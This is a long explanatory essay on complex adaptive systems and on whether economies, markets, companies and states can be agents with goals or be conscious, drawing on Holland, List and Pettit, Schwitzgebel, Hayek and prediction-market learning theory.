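# Complex adaptive systems: can societies and economies be intelligent agents with their own objectives?

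## What complex adaptive systems are, and what it would mean for one to have goals

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that change their behaviour with experience, so that the whole changes too. Economies, ecosystems, immune systems and cities are the usual examples. Such systems keep working under changing conditions with nobody in charge, and some writers have concluded from this that they have aims separate from those of the people or animals in them.

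New York City's food supply is a useful example of a complex adaptive system. Thousands of distributors deliver about 19 billion pounds of food a year to some 42,000 shops, restaurants and institutions, according to the City of New York's *2016 New York City Food Distribution & Resiliency Study Results* (2016). No distributor has more than a 15 per cent share. The outlets hold four to five days' stock on average, so deliveries cannot stop for long. But when one distributor fails, others can often fill the gap.

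Hurricane Sandy strained this arrangement in October 2012. Most wholesalers were unharmed, according to the City of New York's *Other Critical Networks*, but trucks were delayed at the bridges, fuel ran short, and shops in flooded districts lost stock and power. One retailer in Coney Island kept produce cold with dry ice. Another, in East Harlem, hired a bus service to bring in stranded staff. Recovery was uneven, and one small grocer needed nearly two weeks to restore its supply, according to Food & Power's *New York's Looming Food Disaster* (2013). The system did have some central direction. After the storm, governments and charities ran the largest emergency feeding operation in the city's history and handed out more than 2.1 million shelf-stable meals by the end of January. But officials had no overall picture of the food trade. Transport Topics' *Transportation for Urban Eating* reports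 that Mayor Michael Bloomberg ordered a study afterwards because they needed to know more about how the city eats.

### Parts, rules, feedback, emergence

The computer scientist John Holland opened the book *Hidden Order* with the same city and a shopper who goes out for pickled herring, expecting to find it. Holland asked what "enables cities to retain their coherence despite continual disruptions" when nobody plans the whole (quoted in Reason's *Learning Curve*, 1996). Holland worked on the question with colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that the physicist Murray Gell-Mann helped to found in 1984. They called economies, ecologies, embryos and computer networks "complex adaptive systems" because they suspected that the same general principles govern all of them (Holland, 1993).

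*Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines complex adaptive systems by their large numbers of components "that interact and adapt or learn", and lists four features. The components act simultaneously, sending and receiving signals. Each follows conditional rules of the form "if this signal is present, do that". These rules combine into routines that the components can reuse in new situations. The rules also change over time, mostly in ways that improve performance. A grocer who reorders when a shelf is half empty follows a conditional rule, and the order is a signal that triggers a distributor's rules.

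One part's output is another part's input, so effects travel back to where they began. This is called feedback. Negative feedback reduces a change. For example, a shortage raises the price, and the higher price attracts more deliveries. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when shoppers who see shelves running low buy extra and empty them.

Learning is the harder thing to explain, since rewards come late and seldom show which early step earned them. A chess player hears at the end that the game is won, and hears nothing about which of the opening moves mattered. Holland's answer, in computer models called classifier systems, was a small market among rules:

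1. Each rule has a strength, which works like cash. Rules whose conditions hold bid against one another for the right to send their signals.
2. The highest bidders win, and pay their bids to the rules whose signals triggered them.
3. A rule whose signal sets off a rewarding action gains strength, and passes some of the gain back when it next pays its suppliers.
4. Rules that never earn back what they pay grow weak, and a genetic algorithm (a procedure that crossbreeds successful candidates) replaces them with combinations of strong ones.

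After many rounds, the reward reaches the early rules that helped make it possible. Each transfer is local, so no rule needs a record of the whole chain. The *Reason* review applies this idea back to human trade, suggesting that if a network of rules can learn facts that no rule contains, trade networks may learn facts that no trader knows.

Emergence is when the interaction of the parts produces a pattern in the whole that no single part has or intends, such as a stock-market crash. In the 1990s Holland and several economists built an artificial stock market in which traders learned to forecast prices as they went, instead of being perfectly rational as standard theory assumed. The model reproduced several features of real markets that had puzzled economists, according to Forrest and Mitchell (2016), two computer scientists who reviewed Holland's work. They add that the field's agreed list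 of properties falls well short of a formal definition, and that researchers still dispute how far real adaptive systems obey the principles Holland proposed.

Gell-Mann (1996), in *Plectics*, described a complex adaptive system as one that finds regularities in the data it receives and compresses them into "schemata", compact models that describe the world or prescribe behaviour. Schemata compete, and their consequences in the world determine which survive. This description and Holland's are nearly equivalent for a single learning animal, but they may differ for an economy. A crowd of traders who learn from one another already satisfies Holland's definition, whereas under Gell-Mann's we must also ask where the economy, as distinct from the traders, keeps its schemata. Gell-Mann counted markets among the examples, but also warned that people had done "much mischief" by exaggerating the role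 of scientific metaphors in human affairs.

### Five claims that are easy to run together

Someone who calls an economy intelligent might mean any of the following.

1. It adapts: past events change the way it responds to new ones.
2. It processes information: its behaviour depends on signals that it gathers from many places and combines.
3. It behaves as if it pursued an objective: there is some outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about and keeps adjusting to bring about, whether or not anyone chose that outcome.
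4. It is an agent.
5. It is conscious: there is something it is like to be that system.

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency. An agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its representations. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The definition concerns only what the representations and goals do, so it leaves open whether neurons, circuits or committees produce them.

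What counts as a representation is less clear than the tea example suggests. Holland thought that every adaptive system uses internal models, but many of these are tacit. Evolution fitted the eye to the laws of optics, as the *Reason* review points out, but the eye contains no description of those laws. If a tacit fit like this counts as a belief, many adaptive systems meet the first condition for agency. Otherwise, the condition excludes most of them, perhaps all except animals, some machines and well-organised groups.

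The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside a system. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as if it had beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what it ought to do given those. This works very well for a chess opponent but is useless for a volcano, which physics predicts better. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour. He later held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List accepts the test but treats successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold. So for Dennett successful prediction settles the question, while List could still examine an organisation's internal workings and find that it lacks the required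 states.

### A thermostat, an ant colony, a market and a company

A thermostat registers that the room is below 65 degrees and closes a switch. It processes a little information and behaves as if it pursued an objective. But it does not adapt, at least in Holland's sense, because after ten years it still follows the rule it was built with. The five claims therefore do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, allows that a thermostat might qualify as an agent in a very basic sense, but adds that little is gained by calling it one when a mechanical explanation is available. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives an example where attributing a goal is more useful. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. A description of its physiology is unlikely to reveal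 what those movements have in common, but saying that the animal is looking for food does. A thermostat has only one response to one cue, so it has no variety of behavior for a goal to unify.

Ant colonies are harder to classify. Johnson (2001) describes how the biologist Deborah Gordon followed colonies in the Arizona desert for years to connect the behaviour of single ants with that of the colony. An ant responds to scents and to the other ants it meets, while the colony moves workers between foraging and nest repair as conditions change. Gordon found that older colonies react to disturbance more steadily than young ones, even though a worker lives for about a year and a colony for fifteen or more. The colony therefore adapts, processes information and keeps adjusting its foraging to the food available. It is less clear whether it represents anything. Foragers return faster when food is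 plentiful, and their return prompts more ants to leave the nest. One could call the rate of return the colony's belief about food, but it is not obvious that predictions would be worse if one just called it a rate.

A market adapts and processes information on a far larger scale. When herring is scarce, its price rises, buyers cut back, importers bring in more, and the shortage shrinks. For a single good, this resembles a thermostat, except that the setting changes whenever tastes, incomes or costs change, and nobody has written it down. Econlib calls such an order "an unintended order of intentional action", which attributes all the intentions to the buyers and sellers. On that reading, a market can process information without having an objective. Even if we grant the market an objective for each good, we would still have to find its own representations and goals before calling it an agent.

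A company's accounts and forecasts depict how things stand, its budgets and targets depict how they should be, and its procedures turn the two into orders and hirings. List counts firms and states as agents, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because nobody explains anything by ascribing a collective goal to them. A natural objection is that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is only shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. Whether an economic system has goals may also depend on the level considered. Holland pointed out in *Complex Adaptive Systems* that economies are hierarchies, with departments inside companies, companies inside sectors, and sectors inside national economies. Showing that a company has goals would not show that its industry has any.

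It also would not show that the company feels anything. List distinguishes awareness, which is access to information that a system can report and use, from experience, which is the felt quality of pain or of the colour red. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a fact in an investigation. List argues tentatively, relying on one contested theory of consciousness, that groups have no experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Kramer argues in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that List rejects group experience too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate information to the degree that the theory requires. Whether a group has goals can be decided without settling this dispute, because List's three conditions do not require experience.

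### Objectives and utility functions

Economists often describe a company as maximising a utility function, which is a stronger claim than saying it has an objective. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, with u(x) greater than u(y) whenever the system prefers x to y, and the system always picks the available outcome with the highest number. If the system knows which outcome each option will produce, only the order of the numbers matters. If the outcomes are uncertain, the usual theory is that the system picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

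Some patterns of choice don't fit any utility function. Suppose a committee chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The committee may still push hard for a particular outcome at any given moment, but it has no single ranking of outcomes that it is trying to satisfy.

Holland treated the objective function in control theory, profit in economics, fitness in biology and payoff in games as corresponding terms. The comparison is useful for building models, though these quantities have very different origins. An engineer chooses an objective function and an owner may choose to pursue profit, but nobody chose fitness, which measures what survived and reproduced.

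### Where the idea comes from

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an "artificial man", with the sovereign for its soul, magistrates for its joints, and reward and punishment for its nerves. Hobbes's state has makers and a ruler, but Adam Smith's account in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) requires neither. A merchant who seeks only private gain promotes, as if "led by an invisible hand", an end that the merchant never intended. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, supplied a mechanism for purposeful behavior. A device that measures the gap between its present state and a target, and acts to reduce it, behaves purposefully, whatever it is made of. Forrest and Mitchell describe Holland as a direct intellectual descendant of Wiener and the other cyberneticians.

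### Four views

List and Philip Pettit hold that suitably organised groups, such as companies, courts and states, are agents in their own right. The economist Friedrich Hayek and his followers hold that markets and societies use knowledge that no member has, but have no goals of their own. Axtell names Hayek as a precursor of research on complex adaptive systems. Other writers argue that competition keeps the firms and practices that serve growth or profit and removes the rest, until the economy as a whole pursues ends that nobody in it chose. Individualists reply that only people have goals, and that talk of what a company or an economy wants is shorthand for a longer account of the people involved.

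These camps disagree about what a goal is, particularly whether steady adjustment towards an outcome is enough. They also disagree about whether many people's preferences can add up to a consistent ranking, what selection produces when it acts on colonies, firms or whole industries, and how capable collectives are when measured. Several compare companies and markets with machines that optimise objectives people do not fully grasp. List even classes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social.

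## The view that organised groups are agents in their own right

Economists often explain a company's prices by what the company wants and expects: for example, it cuts its price because it wants profit and expects demand to fall. Political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union, each choosing its best move given the other's. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit think such explanations are literally true, at least for groups organised in the right way.

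### The argument from explanation

List argues from the practice of social science:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we treat them as agents.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that those collectives really are agents.

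In physics, people already believe that things are real because they are needed in explanations. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields, for example, because we cannot explain certain phenomena without them. This reason is provisional because a better theory might not need the property, or there might be some special reason to doubt the current theory.

The claim about social science is harder to defend. List notes that economists apply the same model of rational choice to firms as to people, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model better than any human does. But an economist can model a firm as a single decision-maker for convenience, while agreeing that a longer explanation in terms of managers and contracts would account for the same prices. In an earlier version of the argument, List required only that our best theories attribute agency to groups, which is easy to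 confirm from a textbook. The later version requires that we cannot do without the attribution. The conclusion needs this stronger requirement, but meeting it means showing that the longer explanation fails.

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three alternatives to the view that organised groups are agents in their own right. The first is that talk of a group's goals is metaphorical. The second is that the group's agency belongs to a particular person or set of people, such as the board. The third, which is close to what individualists believe, is that a theory of society does not need group agents.

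List accepts that the argument leaves a gap. An agent's beliefs must be coherent enough to guide action, but the members of a group usually disagree. Realists about group agency therefore have to explain how an organisation could turn its members' differing opinions into one coherent set of beliefs.

### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that this problem arises in courts. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) use the following pattern of opinions.

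| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. Yet if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, a combination the law rules out. This happens because different pairs of judges form the majorities on the contract and the breach. Judges 1 and 3 think there was a contract, judges 2 and 3 think there was a breach, and only judge 3 thinks there were both.

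To be consistent, the court has to take a view that most of its members reject. If it lets the votes on contract and breach settle the verdict, it will hold the defendant liable, although two of its three members think otherwise. If it votes on the verdict alone, it will find the defendant not liable, but to give consistent reasons it will have to deny that there was a contract or that it was breached, and a majority accepts each of those claims.

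A group can even reach a decision that all its members oppose. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each point, so the company will buy the guard if it reasons from the majority view on each one.

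A group may also meet the problem when it votes on connected questions at different times. In another of their examples, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the members may well vote against doing so, with a different majority deciding each vote. If the party wants others to rely on its word, it then has to overrule its members or break an earlier promise. Pettit thinks that any group with a lasting purpose will face such choices, because it has to answer for its record to its members and to outsiders.

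If the court holds the defendant liable, "the court believes the defendant is liable" cannot be shorthand for "most of the judges believe it", since most of them don't. So the simplest way to translate group beliefs into individual ones fails. But as List acknowledges, the judges' opinions on all three questions, together with the court's procedure, still completely determine the verdict. An individualist can therefore explain the ruling by citing the votes and the rule for combining them, but cannot find the court's opinion on a question by looking only at what the judges think about that question.

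### Why no voting rule removes the problem

One might hope that some cleverer rule would always keep a group consistent. List and Pettit proved that none will, if the rule also has to meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every combination of opinions the members might hold, provided that each member's own opinions are rational.
- *Anonymity.* All members count equally, so if two of them swapped opinions the result would be the same.
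- *Systematicity.* The group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit call a person's opinions rational if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Opinions are complete if the person accepts each proposition at issue or its negation, and deductively closed if the person also accepts any proposition at issue that follows from the ones already accepted. The theorem is that no rule meeting the three conditions always gives the group opinions that are rational in this sense. It covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two independent propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation.

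The court example shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the defendant breached it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". If all judges count equally and the rule treats all propositions alike, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction. Rejecting them all means accepting "P and Q" while rejecting P, which is also a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so a rule that required unanimity or adopted the minority's view would fail too.

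The same problem arises in larger groups. We can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, and the three propositions will still have equal support. If the number of members is even, the problem also arises whenever half of them accept "P and Q" and half reject it, because the proposition and its negation are then tied.

Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved a similar theorem about combining preferences, but Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that the usual theory of preferences cannot explain the court's dilemma. The difficulty comes from the logical links between questions.

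To avoid this problem, a group has to give up a requirement, such as that its rule work for every combination of members' opinions. It can do without that requirement if its members' opinions happen to fit a pattern that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. Opinions fit this pattern if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent, so the majority's opinions are consistent too. The three judges can't be lined up this way. Judge 3 would have to stand in the middle to keep the supporters of P together and the supporters of Q together, but judge 3 is the only one who accepts "P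 and Q", so the judges who reject it would stand on both sides.

Giving up anonymity would let one member decide everything, which would make the opinions consistent but hardly the group's. Giving up completeness would let the group withhold judgment on anything its members do not all accept. The judges in the contract case do not all agree on any question, so under this rule the court could not reach a verdict.

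That leaves systematicity. A group can treat some questions as basic and derive its answers to the others, or treat earlier decisions as binding on later ones. But this gives members a reason to misreport their opinions, which Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) discuss as manipulation. If the court decides by the premises, judge 1, who doubts the breach, can change the ruling from liable to not liable by pretending to doubt the contract too.

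Still, this solution comes closest to what a reasoning person does, which is to settle some matters, reason from them, and accept the conclusion even when their first reaction to it would have been different. But to be an agent, a group needs goals and some means of acting on them, as well as consistent judgements. A computer could apply the same rule to a survey of strangers and produce a perfectly consistent set of judgements, and nobody would think that the strangers had become an agent.

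### Strikes, villages and markets

Cooperation doesn't create a group agent either. When workers strike, or villagers join to provide something they all need, List holds that the agents are still the individuals, even if they share an intention and bring about an effect together. Two people who carry a piano downstairs must each intend to do it with the other, but we can explain what they do without giving the pair its own beliefs and goals.

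A group can be an agent even if its members disagree. The members of a government may fight bitterly over what the state should pursue, but List still counts the state as an agent as long as we need to ascribe goals to it to explain what it does overall.

A market looks more like the strike than the court. Buyers and sellers respond to one another, but they have no procedure for settling what the market as a whole believes, and nobody has to make Tuesday's price consistent with a commitment made on Monday. A New York food distributor with a board and a budget may qualify as an agent, and so may the city government that ordered a study of the food trade after Hurricane Sandy, but the trade itself probably doesn't. Pettit (2023) also counts the states that rule over societies and represent them abroad as group agents, but this claim doesn't cover a society's economy.

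List's argument could still apply to markets, because it makes agency depend on what our best explanations require. If economists could not explain a market without attributing beliefs and goals to it, he would have the same provisional reason to call it an agent.

### Group agents as artificial intelligence

List's definition of agency leaves open what an agent is made of. The hardware can be biological (animals), electronic (robots) or social (companies), so he treats a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures. The computer scientist Rohit Parikh had already used the term "social software" for voting systems and other institutions that work like computations. Companies and AI systems both combine inputs from many sources, revise their beliefs when new information arrives, and need some overall consistency to function.

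Much of this follows from the broad definition of agency, so we can learn little from the classification alone about how capable companies are or where their goals come from. List also notes a difference between companies and AI systems. A company is made up of people, and what it thinks and does depends on what they think and do. People usually only design an AI system and start it, after which it may need little or no help from them.

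List draws the parallel because he is concerned with responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In such cases List would hold the company itself responsible, as well as any guilty individuals. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, must have the information it needs to do so, and must control its choice. The lack of a person to blame is not enough to make a company responsible, since a hurricane can also do damage that is no person's fault. List thinks that some companies meet the conditions through their compliance departments and ethics committees, and that regulators should require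 powerful organisations to meet them. He proposes a similar rule for AI systems in high-stakes settings, with human legal representatives taking responsibility where the system cannot.

### Could a country be conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues for group consciousness from views materialists already hold. Materialists believe people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Most also think rabbits are conscious, and Schwitzgebel argues they should say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies.

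He invents two species to show what follows from this. Sirian supersquids have brains distributed over a thousand detachable limbs, which exchange light signals while they roam the sea. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, enjoy Shakespeare, and have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. If both are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals, so it is hard to say why a country could not be conscious too.

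Schwitzgebel compares how much information passes between neurons in a brain and between people in the United States. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light receptors. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation these receptors receive counts as coming from other people, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections. He agrees that quantity is not enough, because a huge download would not be conscious. But the United States also uses its information to pursue goals and monitor itself. For example, it responded to the attacks of September 2001, it counts its inhabitants, and it announces its positions to other countries. Schwitzgebel doubts that a rabbit does better on any criterion for consciousness that materialists usually propose.

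One way to avoid the conclusion is to adopt an anti-nesting principle, on which no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated such a principle for pain. Schwitzgebel objects using a case borrowed from the philosopher Ned Block, in which tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and take over the work of some neurons. On this principle, you would stop being conscious, even though you would act and talk exactly as before.

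Kammerer (2015) offers a narrower principle in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*. A whole lacks a conscious state that its organisation would otherwise give it if some part can play its role only by consciously representing the whole, and the whole would lose that organisation if no part played such a role. On this principle, the antheads are still conscious, because their insects have no concept of the mammoth they belong to and neurons could do the same work. The United States is not conscious, because it could not behave in such complex ways if its citizens never thought about it.

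Schwitzgebel (2016) replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* by imagining Leo, who manages video feeds from an ocean trench for a group that is conscious. On Monday Leo knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose sight of the trench. His work now depends on his thought about the group, so Kammerer's principle seems to imply that the group's visual experience of the trench disappears that day and returns on Thursday, when Leo feels better, although the feeds have been the same all week. Kammerer could demand a stricter kind of requirement, but Schwitzgebel suspects that no real case would meet it.

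Kammerer also defends the principle on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we should not ascribe consciousness to a group if its members' mental states already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel answers that the group-level explanation is often simpler. For example, we can say that an army landed at a certain place because that place offered the clearest path to the capital, whereas an account of every soldier's motives would be much longer. List gives a similar reason for believing in group agents. However, this reasoning supports ascribing goals to groups better than ascribing feelings to them, since the explanation works equally well if the army experiences nothing.

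The Leo case is a problem for Kammerer's view but does not refute it, and Schwitzgebel accepts that every theory in this area has some strange consequences. He is also unsure what to conclude from his original argument. It may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or a reason to distrust any universal theory of mind.

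### List's argument from integrated information

List addresses the challenge using integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed. The theory links a system's degree of consciousness to a quantity, Φ, that measures how far the system is from dividing into two independent parts. In the simplified version that List uses, we split the system into two parts, A and B, hold A's present state fixed, and set B's at random. The more uncertain this makes A's next state, the more A depends on B. We measure B's dependence on A in the same way and add the two. Φ is this sum for the split where the parts depend on each other least, after adjusting for their sizes.

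Two switches that each copy the other's last position have a Φ of 2 bits, because each one's next position depends entirely on the other, while two switches that each reverse their own position have a Φ of zero.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a company or a state. First, large organisations divide into departments that depend more on their own members than on one another. Second, even a board of directors could still do much of its job if some of its members acted at random, because the others would respond sensibly and the procedures would stay in place. Third, most of the information processing happens inside individual heads, which List connects with an objection the philosopher David Chalmers had suggested to Schwitzgebel. List concludes that an organisation's Φ is probably far below that of a mouse. He thinks Schwitzgebel is using a looser notion of integration when he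 calls the United States highly integrated.

These estimates are informal because calculating Φ requires a complete diagram of how the parts affect one another, which we lack even for brains. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also challenged the theory itself by describing a possible system that does only mechanical arithmetic yet has a very high Φ. List replies that his own argument requires only that high Φ be necessary for consciousness, so it still holds if some systems with high Φ feel nothing. It would fail if consciousness could occur without high Φ.

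Tononi's theory also contains an exclusion postulate, by which only the most integrated level in a nested system is conscious. Since people are presumably more integrated than their organisations, this would rule out group consciousness directly. Schwitzgebel finds the postulate's consequences absurd, because in a large enough election with enough ballot measures, one more postal vote might make the electorate more integrated than any voter's brain, and so make every voter unconscious. List doesn't rely on the postulate, which makes his case stronger.

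The question matters to List because it affects what we might owe to group agents. He argues that only beings with experience, or the potential for it, can matter for their own sake. An oil company should therefore be held responsible for its spills as an agent, but it should have only the rights that serve the people, and perhaps the animals, affected by what it does.

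## The view that markets and societies process information but want nothing

A market has no procedure like a court's for making its judgements consistent with one another, but Hayek thought markets could still use knowledge very well. In the 1940s, economists were arguing about whether a central board could run an economy as efficiently as competition does. Hayek (1945) replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board could never collect the knowledge it would need.

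### Hayek's tin

Hayek argued that an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" as well as scientific knowledge. A shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about temporary opportunities. Hayek allowed that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but statistics cannot convey this local knowledge to a central board, because officials compile them by combining items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

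So the people on the spot should decide, but they also need to know how their plans fit with everyone else's. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or one source of supply fails. Either way, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and its users economise. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, the substitutes for those, and everything made of tin. Most of the people who adjust never learn what caused the scarcity, and they don't need to.

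Hayek compared prices with the values in one person's head. A single planner who had all the facts would give each resource a number showing its importance relative to the others. When something changed, the planner would work with these numbers instead of reviewing every use of every resource. Prices serve the same purpose for many people.

That comes close to calling the economy a mind, but Hayek had two reasons not to. First, the ends belong to the people, since only they know how much each end matters to them. Second, he disagreed with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had written that consumers who value goods thereby also value the means of producing them. Hayek answered that one proposition implies another only for a mind that considers both. Different people know what consumers want and what producers can supply, so an economist has to show how their dealings with one another produce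 the price.

Hayek used the tin story as an illustration and did not measure anything. He left open how much of what people know gets into a price and whose knowledge affects it most. Both questions have exact answers for a simpler kind of market.

### A price that follows Bayes' rule

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay one dollar if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents looks like a probability of 0.60, but it is not obvious whose probability it is. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, answered this for a market of Kelly bettors, traders who stake whatever fraction of their wealth makes it grow fastest in the long run. (Staking everything on each favourable bet would give a higher expected profit, but a single loss would ruin the trader.)

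Let m be the price and p a trader's own probability for the event.

1. If p is above m, the trader stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event. If p is below m, they stake (m − p)/m against it.
2. The bets on the two sides balance only when m = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is trader i's share of the total wealth. So the price is the average belief, weighted by wealth.
3. If the event happens, each trader's wealth changes by a factor of p/m. If it doesn't, the factor is (1 − p)/(1 − m).

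Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, uses the same factors. Suppose a hypothesis has weight w, an event has probability p if the hypothesis is true, and your overall probability for the event is m. If the event happens, the hypothesis's weight should become w × p/m. So if we treat each trader as a hypothesis and the trader's share of the wealth as its weight, the payouts change the weights as Bayes' rule requires.

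Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 dollars. Ana gives the event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, so the price is 0.60.

| | Belief | Stake | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 50.0 on the event | 133.3 | 50.0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 33.3 against it | 66.7 | 150.0 |
| Next price | | | 0.667 | 0.500 |

Suppose the event happens and the same bet is offered again. Neither trader has changed their mind, but Ana now has two-thirds of the money, so the price is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.667. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses would reach the same number, though nobody in the market did that calculation.

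Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a hundred Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about the probability of an event. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, traders who believed the probability was near two-thirds held most of the money. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the probabilities that a Bayesian with no initial opinion would have assigned to them after seeing the same results. Holland's classifier systems, in which successful rules gain strength and can then outbid others, work in a similar way.

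The market also does well when none of the traders has the right model. We can score a forecaster by log loss, which adds −ln(x) whenever an outcome occurs that the forecaster gave probability x. Over any series of outcomes, the market's total loss exceeds trader i's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's initial share of the wealth. This is because the trader's final share is wᵢ × e^(market's loss − trader's loss), and no share can exceed 1. With a hundred traders who start with equal wealth, the market's total loss therefore exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however long the market runs.

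All this assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price and learn nothing from the price. Many real bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount. Someone who stakes a fraction λ of it in effect defers partly to the market, because they bet exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is their own belief and m is the market price. When every simulated trader staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price overreacted to recent outcomes, as if the weight of older ones shrank by about 4 per cent a round. Another problem is that starting wealth sets how much each trader's belief counts at first, like a Bayesian prior, but rich traders may be no better informed than poor ones.

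### Markets as learning algorithms

The connection with learning does not depend on Kelly betting. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, studied markets in which people trade with an automatic market maker. It keeps a count, q, of the shares sold on each outcome, and a formula turns the counts into prices. In a popular version, the Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule, the formula is

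price of outcome i = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b),

where b is a number that the organiser chooses. With two outcomes, no sales yet and b = 100, both prices are 0.50. A trader who buys 50 shares of one outcome pays about 28 dollars and moves its price to 0.62. If b were 1,000, the same purchase would move the price only to 0.51.

Computer scientists already had this formula from the problem of learning from expert advice. In that problem, an algorithm assigns weights to several experts, observes each expert's loss, and updates the weights. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero, even when an adversary chooses the losses. One such algorithm, Weighted Majority, gives expert i a weight proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate. If we replace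 experts with outcomes and count each share bought as a loss of −1, the weights become the market maker's prices, with η = 1/b.

Chen and Vaughan proved that this holds for the class of markets with convex cost functions, which correspond to a family of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader. An algorithm that simply follows the leader relies only on the expert with the best record so far, and can be wrong every time if two experts take turns to fail. A regularizer is a penalty that steadies the weights given to the experts, and a market's cost function has the same effect. But the data for this kind of learning are the trades, so the theorem is about how well prices summarise the trades. No one can learn anything from the prices if the traders know nothing.

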